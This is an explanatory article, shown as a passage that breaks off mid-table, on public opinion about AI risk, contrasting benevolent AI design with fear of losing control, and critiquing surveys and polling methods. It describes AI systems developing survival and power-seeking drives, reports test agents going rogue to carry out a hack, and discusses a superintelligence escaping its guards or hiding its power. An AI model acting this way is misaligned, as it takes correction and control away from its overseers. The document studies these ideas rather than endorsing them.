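# Public attitudes toward AI risk: designing AI to be benevolent and the fear of losing control of it

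## The two positions and how surveys measure them

Public attitudes toward AI risk are the views people outside the field hold about the harm artificial intelligence might do and what should be done to prevent it. Researchers study these views through opinion polls, experiments and interviews. Two positions recur in discussions of advanced AI, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The benevolent-design view is that people can and should build advanced AI with aims and values that are good for people. The loss-of-control view is that advanced AI may act against human wishes, and people may be unable to correct or stop it.

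The two sound like opposing camps. Much of the opposition disappears, though, once one writes out what each position claims.

### What each position claims

The benevolent-design view rests on three premises:

1. An AI's aims come from its makers.
2. The makers can specify good aims and instil them.
3. The makers will in fact do so.

Yudkowsky (2001) stated the first premise in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, writing that AI minds will differ from human ones and that the differences "are subject to our design decisions". Alignment research addresses the second premise by trying to make an AI's aims and conduct match what its makers, its users or humanity want. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Outlook Business reported. The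 third premise concerns people more than machines, since a company that knows how to build a kind AI may still skip the work to beat a rival. OpenAI now argues for shared rules among AI labs partly so that the cautious ones do not fall behind, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

The loss-of-control view has three premises as well:

1. AI may surpass people.
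2. It may pursue aims nobody chose.
3. People may be unable to stop it.

The middle step, in which an AI acquires aims nobody gave it, puzzles newcomers most, but researchers describe several ways it could happen. Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the makers want, and a capable system can become extremely good at the stand-in. Aims can also drift as a system adapts to new surroundings. And whatever a system is trying to do, it will usually do it better if it stays switched on and has more resources, so it could develop a drive for survival and power that nobody built in. On the last step, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He wrote this in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), which explains why he agreed to help oversee the company's safety work.

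Each of these premises is uncertain, and their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 50% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened would give the whole chain a one in eight chance. That person thinks loss of control is unlikely but still has good reason to worry about it.

Critics challenge the basis of this argument. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as a threat to human existence and found bold claims with little support, along with many papers that tie the danger to machines becoming conscious. The criticism about consciousness is fair to those papers, but it doesn't refute the three premises, none of which refers to consciousness. The reviewers also searched the literature in September 2024, which is a long time ago in this field.

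The benevolent-design view is mainly a prescription for how developers should build AI, with the added claim that this is feasible, while the loss-of-control view is mainly a prediction about what could happen, whatever developers should have done. A person can consistently hold both, just as she can believe that cars should have good brakes and that brakes sometimes fail. The positions conflict only in their strong forms. If developers are certain to give AI good aims, then AI cannot also end up with aims nobody chose.

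### Where the ideas come from

Fiction put benevolent design into circulation early. In 1942 Isaac Asimov published "Runaround", a story whose robots follow three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing; it must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the other two. The ranking matters. Because preventing harm comes before obedience, a law-abiding robot will sometimes refuse an order, so Asimov's reliably good machine is already one that people cannot always command. (Fiction later supplied images for the other side too, such as HAL 9000, the malign spaceship computer in *2001*.)

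In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing voiced the worry about losing control of thinking machines. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which he imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and expected that even then the human species would feel "greatly humbled".

Both positions appear within a few lines of each other in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). The mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one, and so on in an "explosion" that would end in either utopia or the extermination of the human race. He added that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In his better-known 1965 version, he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever have to make, provided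 it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the passage in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Many writers leave out the condition. As a Gizmodo article points out, they also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good said that human survival depended on building such a machine early. When both parts are included, it is hard to assign Good to either position.

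Yudkowsky turned Good's wish into a research programme called "Friendly AI". The institute he co-founded, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent years on the programme and then lost confidence in it. By 2024 the institute had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, and it shifted its work to policy and public warnings.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of modern AI, revived the idea of designing AI to be benevolent at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He argued that any smart AI agent will quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, so attempts to dominate it will fail. He said developers should instead give AI "maternal instincts," because a mother with her baby is the only case we have of a more intelligent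 being controlled by a less intelligent one. The analogy concedes much of the control that people fear losing, since a baby influences its mother because she cares and has no means of overruling her. Hinton also put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

Two months later, Hinton signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, as did Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". Hinton thus both proposes a way to make superintelligence kind and wants nobody to build it yet.

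### Four combinations and a third worry

Two yes-or-no questions, whether AI can be made good and whether it may escape, give four combinations.

| | AI may escape human control | AI will stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can be made good** | Hinton, who wants AI to care for people because he doubts that people can dominate it | A buyer who expects advanced AI to resemble a well-tested self-driving car, safe by design and with a working brake |
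| **AI cannot be made good, at least by its present makers** | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute since about 2024 | Critics of the big technology companies who call runaway AI a fantasy and expect the owners' interests to shape the technology |

OpenAI's leaders belong in the top left with Hinton. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their November 2026 proposal for limits on superintelligence, which warns that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. The critics whom Bareis and colleagues cite fit the bottom right more loosely. They object to monopoly power and to AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups, so they mostly doubt the third premise, that the makers will choose good aims. A pollster who asks only how worried people are about losing control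 can tell which column they belong in, but not which row.

The table leaves out misuse, which here means harm done by people who use AI as a tool rather than harm an AI does on its own. An AI that obeys a fraudster is under perfect control and matches its user's wishes, though not those of humanity. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions a case of each. In October 2026, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, which is misuse. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's own test agents had gone rogue and carried out a hack, which is autonomous harm.

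The remedies for misuse and loss of control can also conflict. An AI that always obeys won't rebel, but it is ideal for a criminal, and to refuse bad orders it needs values it will keep even when its user opposes them. People who fear AI often fear both dangers. Hinton left Google in 2023 over the difficulty of keeping the technology from "bad actors", well before he compared AI and humans to mothers and babies. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named losing control of alignment and concentrating too much power as two separate dangers.

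### Giving up control on purpose

In the table, either people keep control or AI takes it. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should give it away. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. The argument draws on an analogy with self-driving cars, in which more people die if humans insist on driving after the machines have become statistically safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, answered that "we should not be okay" with such a handover. Altman defended human agency in similar terms.

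Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the suggestion that he favours surrendering human free will "absurd". In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports for Newsweek that Amodei distinguished AI that governs society, which he rejects, from AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. Mills relies on unnamed insiders for the mood inside Anthropic, and the critics quoted are the company's competitors, so the reporting is better evidence that people disagree about the question than of how many take each side. Castro suspects that the gap between the executives is narrower than their rhetoric suggests.

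Here too, what people think should happen is easily confused with what they expect to happen. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over the running of society. He told an audience at Harvard that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that a lab employee said much the same about rule by a benevolent AI, which he did not prefer but thought better than everyone dying. A survey respondent who thinks this way might answer "likely", and a reader could mistake that for approval. Amodei's distinction also matters in surveys, because people asked whether AI should make important decisions may be thinking of anything from a braking system to a parliament.

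### How to read a poll

A survey's reliability depends first on who answered it. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, usually through an online panel, and the pollster then sets quotas or applies weights so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. Weights cannot correct for a difference nobody measured, such as a greater fondness for computers among people who fill in online surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examined how 112 studies of AI opinion had recruited their respondents. Only 18 percent used probability samples, while 39 percent adjusted an online sample in some way and 43 percent used online samples with no quotas or adjustments. A petition is even weaker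 evidence of public opinion. The 71,390 signatures on the superintelligence statement show that many people feel strongly, but not what share of the public agrees.

Chance alone moves the results of even a perfect random sample. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the square root is 0.0158 and the margin of error is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. For a subgroup of 250, such as respondents under 30, the margin doubles to about 6 points. In the full sample, one answer's lead over another also has a margin of about 6 points when nearly everyone picks one of the two, so a lead of 52 percent to 48 is within the margin of error. These margins assume random selection. Pollsters often report them for opt-in surveys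 too, but there they hold only if weighting has made the sample representative.

The form of the question matters as much. A rating question asks how worried or favourable someone is about one item at a time, while a forced-choice question asks which of two or more items matters more to them. Suppose 70 of 100 people rate themselves worried about autonomous AI, and 70 rate themselves worried about misuse. At least 40 must be worried about both. If exactly 40 are, and all 100 people then have to choose, the result could be anything from 70–30 to 30–70, depending on how those 40 choose, without anyone changing their mind. A forced choice can therefore make people who share both fears look like two camps, and this caution applies to the American polls of autumn 2026 on autonomous AI and misuse. Forced choice is still useful when people rate everything as worrying, because only a choice shows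 which worry comes first.

With an open-ended question, respondents answer in their own words and researchers sort the answers into themes. The advantage is that the question doesn't suggest a particular worry. But people write down what occurs to them at that moment, so they may not mention a fear they have. Sorting the answers also takes judgement. A careless coder could classify "I'm afraid of who will control it" as loss of control rather than misuse.

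Question wording alone can determine a survey's result. A poll that used the language of the superintelligence statement would count people who never want superintelligence together with people who are keen to have it as soon as it is safe. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, suggest that views also depend on whether people have AI in general or a particular application in mind. Their paper is conceptual and has no data, but Dreksler and colleagues found in their review of surveys that support varies widely from one use to another. The sponsor also matters, because a group that campaigns for a ban and a company that sells AI each have a motive to favour one phrasing and to publicise only the results that suit them.

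Dreksler and colleagues give an example of how the choice of which figures to report can mislead. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked adults whether AI brings more risks or more benefits, 28 percent said more risks, 14 percent said more benefits, and 43 percent, the largest group, said the two were about equal. The 28 percent figure alone makes the public look relaxed, but adding the 14 percent figure shows that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one.

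## Reactions to imagined futures: a British survey and a survey of twelve scenarios

Britain's statistics office asked adults to weigh AI's risks against its benefits but left them to decide which future to picture. Two older surveys described specific futures. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked British adults how they felt about eight things AI might bring. In 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible societies in his book *Life 3.0* and invited visitors to a website to choose among them. Both surveys predate ChatGPT's 2022 release, so they record what people thought before most of them had talked to a capable AI.

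### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study ideas about AI at the University of Cambridge, argue that English-language stories about intelligent machines repeatedly express four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer, but fear becoming less human. They hope to escape drudgery, but fear that nobody will need them. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will come to prefer machines to each other. They also hope machines will give them power over their enemies, but fear that the machines will turn on them. According to Cave and Dihal, the conditions that would fulfil each hope also make the matching fear possible. For example, a weapon intelligent enough to guarantee a country's safety might also be able to threaten that country.

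To find out how the British public saw these hopes and fears, the two worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. The market research firm GfK ran the survey for the BBC, inviting all 20,000 or more members of its online panel. Of these, 1,078 completed it, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the UK population. Cave and colleagues describe the result as nationally representative, but it is an opt-in sample in which about one in twenty of those invited took part. The respondents were also at ease with technology. Only 1 percent owned none of the devices listed, which ranged from smartphones to virtual reality headsets, and only 1 percent chose "technology scares me" as the best description of themselves. The survey ended early for the 15 percent who had not heard of AI or were unsure, which left roughly 900 people to react to the eight statements.

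Respondents read a short definition of AI and then saw the statements in random order, with no indication of which belonged together. They rated their feelings about each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). Cave and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement, and they measured expected likelihood in the same way.

| Hope or fear | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
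|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ease** (hope) | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| **Obsolescence** (fear) | Make people over-reliant on machines and replace them in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| **Immortality** (hope) | Transform medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| **Inhumanity** (fear) | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
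| **Gratification** (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| **Alienation** (fear) | Meet desires so well that people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| **Dominance** (hope) | Strengthen "our" military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| **Uprising** (fear) | Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

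Averaged over the eight statements, 35 percent of respondents were concerned and 14 percent excited. More were concerned than excited about the fears, as expected, but also about two of the hopes, Dominance and Gratification. The result for Gratification is stranger because the statement contained no threat. It described a friend "there to listen whenever we need and ready to meet our every desire". This AI is kind by definition and does what its user wants, yet almost three times as many people were concerned as excited. Cave and colleagues suspect that respondents were thinking of the people such a friend would replace, and some of the written answers express that anxiety. If so, a developer who made an AI reliably kind would still face objections from people who didn't want a machine in that role at all.

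Expectations were less gloomy than feelings. In no pair did more people think the fear likely than the hope, though Gratification and Alienation tied at 18 percent. Cave and colleagues write that most respondents thought Ease, Dominance, Obsolescence and Uprising likely to come true, which overstates their own figures, since even Ease reached only 48 percent. For those four statements "likely" simply beat "unlikely". Many people had no strong feelings either. Depending on the statement, between 41 and 59 percent were neither excited nor concerned by this measure. (The average scores that accompany these shares are best ignored. An average of 7 for Immortality would require nearly everyone to have chosen the highest number in their band.)

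Obsolescence and Alienation were the two most worrying items, each alarming 51 percent of respondents. The researchers meant Obsolescence to be about work and Alienation to be about personal life, but they mistakenly included relationships and socialising in the Obsolescence statement too. The survey therefore cannot separate fear of unemployment from fear of loneliness in the responses to Obsolescence.

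### Smarter weapons and more powerful computers

Dominance and Uprising are the scenarios most directly about control. In Dominance, AI obeys people, who use it against other people. In Uprising, computers surpass people altogether. More respondents thought Dominance was likely (42 percent, compared with 30 percent for Uprising), but more were concerned about Uprising (45 percent, compared with 34 percent for Dominance). In each age group, 30 to 37 percent said Dominance would affect them personally within their lifetimes, and 20 to 23 percent said Uprising would.

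The dominance statement was about "our military power", and some people like the idea of their own country being better armed, as the 17 percent who were excited suggest. A statement about smarter weapons for terrorists or another country's army would probably have alarmed many more. The results are therefore not early evidence that people fear autonomous AI more than they fear its human users. Respondents also rated each scenario, and Cave and colleagues did not report how many were concerned about both, so we can't tell from the figures whether different people hold the two fears.

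The Uprising statement has a different weakness. Its full text, "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", mentions no revolt or harm, so it would fit a superintelligence that ran the world kindly as well as a hostile one. Concern outweighed excitement by more than six to one. Respondents may have assumed that a more powerful machine would be hostile, or they may have disliked the idea of any machine being more powerful than them, however well it behaved. Evidence that developers can give AI good aims could reassure people with the first worry but not those with the second.

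Later researchers used more precise wording, but this ambiguity remained. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, asked whether AI development will lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". This describes what the loss-of-control view predicts much better, but respondents could sincerely answer yes whether they looked forward to a wise machine ruler or dreaded extinction.

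The Uprising idea was familiar to 48 percent of men and 39 percent of women. It was also better known among people with more education and income (47 percent) than among those with less (39 percent). This class difference surprised Cave and colleagues, because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI stories with the killer robot from the *Terminator* films. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 156 mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned any work of fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. People can still absorb an image from a film without mentioning the film. About 8 percent expressed some anxiety when asked only what AI is, often in a single word such as "scary" or "creepy".

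### Control that respondents never had

At the end of the survey, 61.8 percent of respondents said they did not feel able to influence how AI develops. In their explanations, some called the technology unstoppable ("that shit's out of the bottle now"). About 30 percent said that nobody asked for their views or wanted them, and a similar share said they lacked the expertise. Others named the people they thought were in charge, usually companies or politicians, and one complained that governments "are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

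The respondents who felt powerless thought that other people were already in control, whereas the usual picture of losing control assumes that humanity as a whole has it until a machine takes it. Even if a company had perfect oversight of its AI and could correct it or switch it off at any moment, many of these respondents would have no more say than before. For them, the value of a promise to keep "humans" in control would depend on which humans it meant. The respondent who wrote about maniacs went further and presented the makers themselves as the danger, so an AI faithful to its makers would not reassure that person.

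Most people would probably also say they have no influence over medicine or aviation, and Cave and colleagues concede that it's hardly surprising for individuals to feel this way about a large technical industry. They did not ask about another industry for comparison.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

A survey taken once cannot show whether fear is growing. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and extracted some 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated how optimistic each paragraph was about AI's future and marked which hopes and concerns from a fixed list it expressed. One of the concerns, "loss of control", meant humans losing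 control of powerful AI, as in the films about Skynet or in *Ex Machina*.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds multiplied after 2009 as the newspaper covered AI more. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control rose to more than three times its level in the 1980s. Hopes for AI in health care and education rose too, but views of its effect on work became more negative, with fewer articles expecting AI to make work better and more expecting it to take jobs. The simultaneous rise in fears of losing control and hopes for medical uses doesn't show that individual readers held both views, since a newspaper can print opposing views from different people.

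The tripling starts from a small base. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Because they had so little material, they counted a paragraph as expressing a concern if even one worker ticked it. When they checked that rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases. Wrong labels probably did not create the trend. If they were spread evenly over the years, they would have inflated the low early figures proportionally more than the high late ones, making the rise look smaller than it was.

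The articles don't show whether the public shared the fears they reported. One example the two quote, from 2009, describes computer scientists debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. Another, from 2015, reports the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In both, journalists were passing on an alarm raised by experts and celebrities. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was himself a chair of the expert panel whose meeting made the newspaper's front page shortly before coverage took off in 2009.

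Fast and Horvitz tried to get closer to ordinary opinion by training a program on the labelled paragraphs and running it on posts from the discussion site Reddit. In posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, mentions of losing control followed a similar trend to the newspaper's. In a sample of 100 posts, about 80 percent of the program's detections were correct. People who post about AI on Reddit aren't representative of the public, but the similarity makes it less likely that the trend was confined to journalists. The trend data end in 2016, so polls are needed to track later changes.

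### Tegmark's invitation

Tegmark teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the superintelligence statement. In August 2017 he published *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), a page that reported the answers of the first 14,866 people and invited others to take part. He asked what future people wanted because he thought the usual question of what will happen encourages them to treat the future as settled. His survey complements the British one, in which people reported what they felt and expected but not what they wanted.

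The central question was whether people want superintelligent AI, meaning "general intelligence far beyond human level". In the two sentences before it, Tegmark wrote that intelligence has arguably produced everything we love about civilisation, so machine intelligence could help us do even better, and then that "some worry" about machines ending up in control and wonder whether their goals would match ours. Respondents therefore read both a reason for hope and the loss-of-control view before answering, which is fairer than most polls. But Tegmark put the case for superintelligence first and in his own voice, while he attributed the doubts to unnamed others. A pollster who wanted a neutral result would have given the two views equal standing or shown them in random order.

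A separate question asked who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. The conditional wording is useful because it lets people who oppose building superintelligence say how it should be governed.

Tegmark promised to update the tally on the page as more people answered, so the exact shares changed over time. He described the broad results in his TED talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* (2018), attributing them to an unnamed recent opinion poll whose questions match those on the page. Most people wanted superintelligence. They agreed most strongly that life should spread into the cosmos, and much less about who or what should be in charge. Tegmark was amused that some wanted only machines in charge. He found "total disagreement" about the role of humans, even at the most basic level.

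The majority who favoured building superintelligence did not agree on who should run it. Someone who wants an AI servant and someone who wants a wise AI ruler would both say yes to building it, though each might be appalled by the other's plan.

### The twelve societies as tests

The survey's last part asked people to choose among the twelve societies. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised them for the institute in a sentence or two each. She did not sort them, but they fall into a rough order by who could overrule whom. (In the table, cyborgs are people merged with machines, and uploads are human minds running on computers.)

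| Scenario | What happens | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | The AI |
| Protector god | A nearly all-powerful AI makes people happy while hiding itself and leaving them feeling in control | The AI |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals | The AI |
| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humanity | The AI |
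| Descendants | AIs replace people, who come to see them as worthy children | The AIs |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes as little as it can | The AI, on one matter |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth | Its human controllers |
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Nobody in particular |
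| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploads coexist without property, on a guaranteed income | Nobody in particular |
| 1984 | A surveillance state bans certain AI research | A human government |
| Reversion | Society returns to a life without modern technology, in the style of the Amish | People |
| Self-destruction | Humanity wipes itself out before it builds superintelligence | Nobody |

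The benevolent dictator scenario is the most direct test of whether people would accept a good AI that they could not overrule. The AI treats people well, which is the aim of the benevolent-design view, but nobody can stop it, which is the outcome feared in the loss-of-control view. Anyone who chooses this society puts good treatment ahead of human oversight. Rejection is harder to interpret, because a person might object to any rule by a machine, object only to the strict rules, or not believe that the AI would stay benevolent.

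The protector god has at least as much power as the dictator but hides it. Conn writes that it acts only in ways that preserve "our feeling of control of our own destiny", and that many people doubt it exists. People who prefer it to the dictator may care more about feeling free than about being free, but they may also just want fewer rules, since this scenario drops the dictator's strict ones. A better test would describe two lives that differ only in whether people know about the AI.

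In the enslaved god scenario, people keep control of the AI, and its own values hardly matter so long as the confinement holds. Conn writes that what it produces can be good or bad "depending on the human controllers", so misuse is a risk. In *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark warned that absolute power might corrupt whoever held it, that the superintelligence might outwit its guards and escape, and that it may be wrong to enslave a superior mind. Only the worry about escape belongs to the loss-of-control view, so counting every vote against this scenario as fear of runaway AI would misread many voters.

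In the gatekeeper scenario, people build one superintelligence to prevent any others. Its makers would have to give it exactly the right aim and make it too strong for anyone to defeat. The scenario therefore depends on the benevolent-design view being right at least once, for one narrow purpose. It would also permanently limit technological progress. People who doubt that anyone can give a superintelligence a safe aim should prefer to leave the prevention to humans, which on this list means an Orwellian police state or life without modern technology. The list doesn't include a society that keeps its hospitals and computers and agrees, by law or treaty, not to build superintelligence. A low vote for prevention would therefore be weak evidence about support for the kind of ban that the institute later promoted.

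The list also lacks a superintelligence that is kind and that people can switch off. People can control the enslaved god but can't count on its good will, and they have no control over the kindly rulers. Many respondents would presumably have liked both kindness and control, but they had to give up one or choose something else. Their answers therefore reveal more about their priorities than about their ideals. Because the descriptions stipulate how each AI behaves, the answers also don't show how people expect a real superintelligence to treat them.

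Tegmark's favourite was an AI that is not enslaved but "treats us well because its values are aligned with ours", which he credited to Yudkowsky's idea of friendly AI. He said it would make people masters of their own destiny. That seems too generous, because people living beside a much more capable, unconfined AI would be masters of their destiny only as long as the AI allowed it. In this respect, his favourite future is close to the protector god scenario.

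### Reading 14,866 volunteers

These 14,866 people came across the survey because they had heard of Tegmark, his book or his institute, and they cared enough about superintelligence to answer questions about it. People who find the subject silly or had never heard of it had little reason to take part.

Enthusiasm can distort such a tally badly. Let *p* be the share of the public that wants superintelligence, and suppose these people are *r* times as likely as everyone else to take the survey. Their share of the answers is then

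*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

If 30 percent of the public want superintelligence and they are four times as likely to respond as everyone else, they make up 1.2 / 1.9, or 63 percent, of the answers. A million more volunteers of the same kind would not change that share. The distortion could also run the other way, because the institute is best known for warning about AI and may have attracted worried people. The tally does not show which effect was stronger.

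More careful sampling was possible at the time. In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then at Oxford, had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample of Americans, and it still called its findings "more suggestive than conclusive". Tegmark's statement that "most people" want superintelligence deserved at least as much caution. It is also hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's own 2025 national poll, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, in which three-quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. Opinion may have changed in the eight years between the surveys, but the respondents were too different for a comparison to show whether it did.

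The same caution applies to the contrast with the British results, where only 7 percent were excited by computers becoming more powerful than people. Intelligence "far beyond human level" sounds more appealing than computers "more powerful than us", which implies that people have lost. Tegmark also asked what people wanted, whereas Cave and colleagues asked how they felt, and a person can want something and still be nervous about it. Differences in the people, the wording and the task all widen the gap between the results, and there is no way to measure how much each contributed.

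A large open survey is better suited to finding opinions that a small sample would miss. If one person in 500 wanted machines alone to be in charge, and such people were no more likely than others to respond, a survey the size of the British one would include about two of them, and one the size of Tegmark's about 30. Tegmark's respondents also disagreed about whether humans or machines should have the last word. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since most of them had sought out the subject and many had presumably read a long book about it.

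## Good values or a human in charge: what people would build into an AI

Tegmark's benevolent dictator imposed strict rules, so people could have rejected it because of its rules, not because an AI was in power. In 2022 Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested attitudes to AI rule more cleanly by describing wise, well-meaning decision-makers to Americans and varying whether they were humans or AIs. The researcher Beth Barnes supervised the work, which the two did at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field.

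### Procedures for settling moral disagreements

Giving an AI good values is difficult because people disagree about what is good. On abortion, for example, developers could have the AI follow a procedure that both sides accept, such as a vote or a debate, instead of building in one side's view. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe call these procedures "reflection mechanisms". Their first survey, summarised in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (2022), tested the idea on about 1,000 American online workers, who were not nationally representative.

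These people did disagree. About 20 percent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral and about 45 percent strongly disagreed. More than 80 percent thought they were unlikely to change their minds on moral questions within ten years. They then rated seven ways of finishing a sentence that began "A good social policy":

- is created by a representative body, such as an elected government
- is created by a team of world-class experts
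- maximises happiness
- has the consent of most people
- has the approval of my friends and family
- comes from thinking about the issue for a really long time
- results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree

On average, respondents agreed with all seven procedures. They agreed most with democracy and were closest to neutral on experts and on friends and family. Agreement rose when the researchers set the procedures in a "good future society" of very intelligent, well-meaning people. It fell when respondents had to imagine a procedure reaching the opposite of their own view on abortion, but they still agreed on average with every procedure except friends and family.

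"Maximises happiness" is a goal rather than a procedure, and people on both sides of the abortion debate could agree with it without resolving their disagreement. Respondents also expected most of these procedures to end up closer to their own opinions, and the more they expected this, the more they tended to approve. It is easy to accept a procedure you expect to favour your side, so the abortion scenario is the best test in the survey, and the procedures passed it only narrowly.

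### The same question with AIs in charge

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe ran a follow-up survey later that year to see what would change the result. Rewording the answer options had little effect. Agreement fell when the decision-makers held different political or moral views from the respondent, and when respondents were reminded that decision-makers have flaws.

They then replaced the people of the good future society with machines, asking respondents to assume a future where "all decision makers are artificial intelligences". The "benevolent AIs" in the question were much smarter than the smartest people today and better educated than professors, and they considered every perspective and intended to find the best solution. Agreement with the seven statements was much lower than for the future humans. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe concluded that people trust human decision-makers much more than AIs, and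 that they will hand power to a procedure as long as trustworthy humans control it.

They base this on the claim that the two scenarios differ only in who decides, but the wordings differ in other ways. In the human version, *everyone* is brilliant, well educated and has everything they physically need. The AI version describes only the decision-makers. It therefore drops the universal wisdom, the end of poverty and any role for ordinary people in the decisions, as well as the human rulers. These other differences may explain some of the drop in approval.

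Some of the statements also make little sense with AIs in charge. It is hard to picture an elected government, or a policy that friends and family agree with, in a society where every decision-maker is a machine, and confused respondents may have rated these statements lower. Other respondents may have doubted that the AIs would stay benevolent, as with Tegmark's dictator. They could hold the loss-of-control view without objecting in principle to being ruled by a machine.

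The two surveys being compared also had different respondents. This is probably a minor problem, since the repeated questions got similar answers both times. But people in the follow-up also answered questions about flawed or disagreeable decision-makers, and if those questions came first, they may have made people suspicious.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to read one of four descriptions of rulers: wise humans or wise AIs, each with or without a power for citizens to overrule them. If the AIs were unpopular only when citizens couldn't overrule them, people would be objecting to the lack of human oversight. If the AIs were unpopular either way, people would dislike AI rulers as such. The existing result supports only the claim that people trust AIs less than humans when both are described as wise and well-intentioned.

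### Instructions for an AI that does as it is told

The same researchers published a third survey in March 2023, though they ran it before the release of ChatGPT. They asked 1,000 Americans what instructions a company should give to an AI smarter than any human. There were three such AIs:

- a personal assistant, which might advise on a career or on whether an abortion is morally acceptable
- a government adviser, which might draft a housing bill or say whether abortion should be legal
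- a robot employee, which might design a suspension bridge or start a company to improve the community

Each was "neither good nor evil" and simply very good at fulfilling the intent of its instructions. This wording removes loss of control from the problem, so the answers show what people would ask of an AI that they could count on to obey. Respondents rated five instructions, either by how the AI should work or by how far they would trust it. The approximate order across the three AIs was:

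| Rank | What the AI should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Think about many possible outcomes and take the action it believes is best for society |
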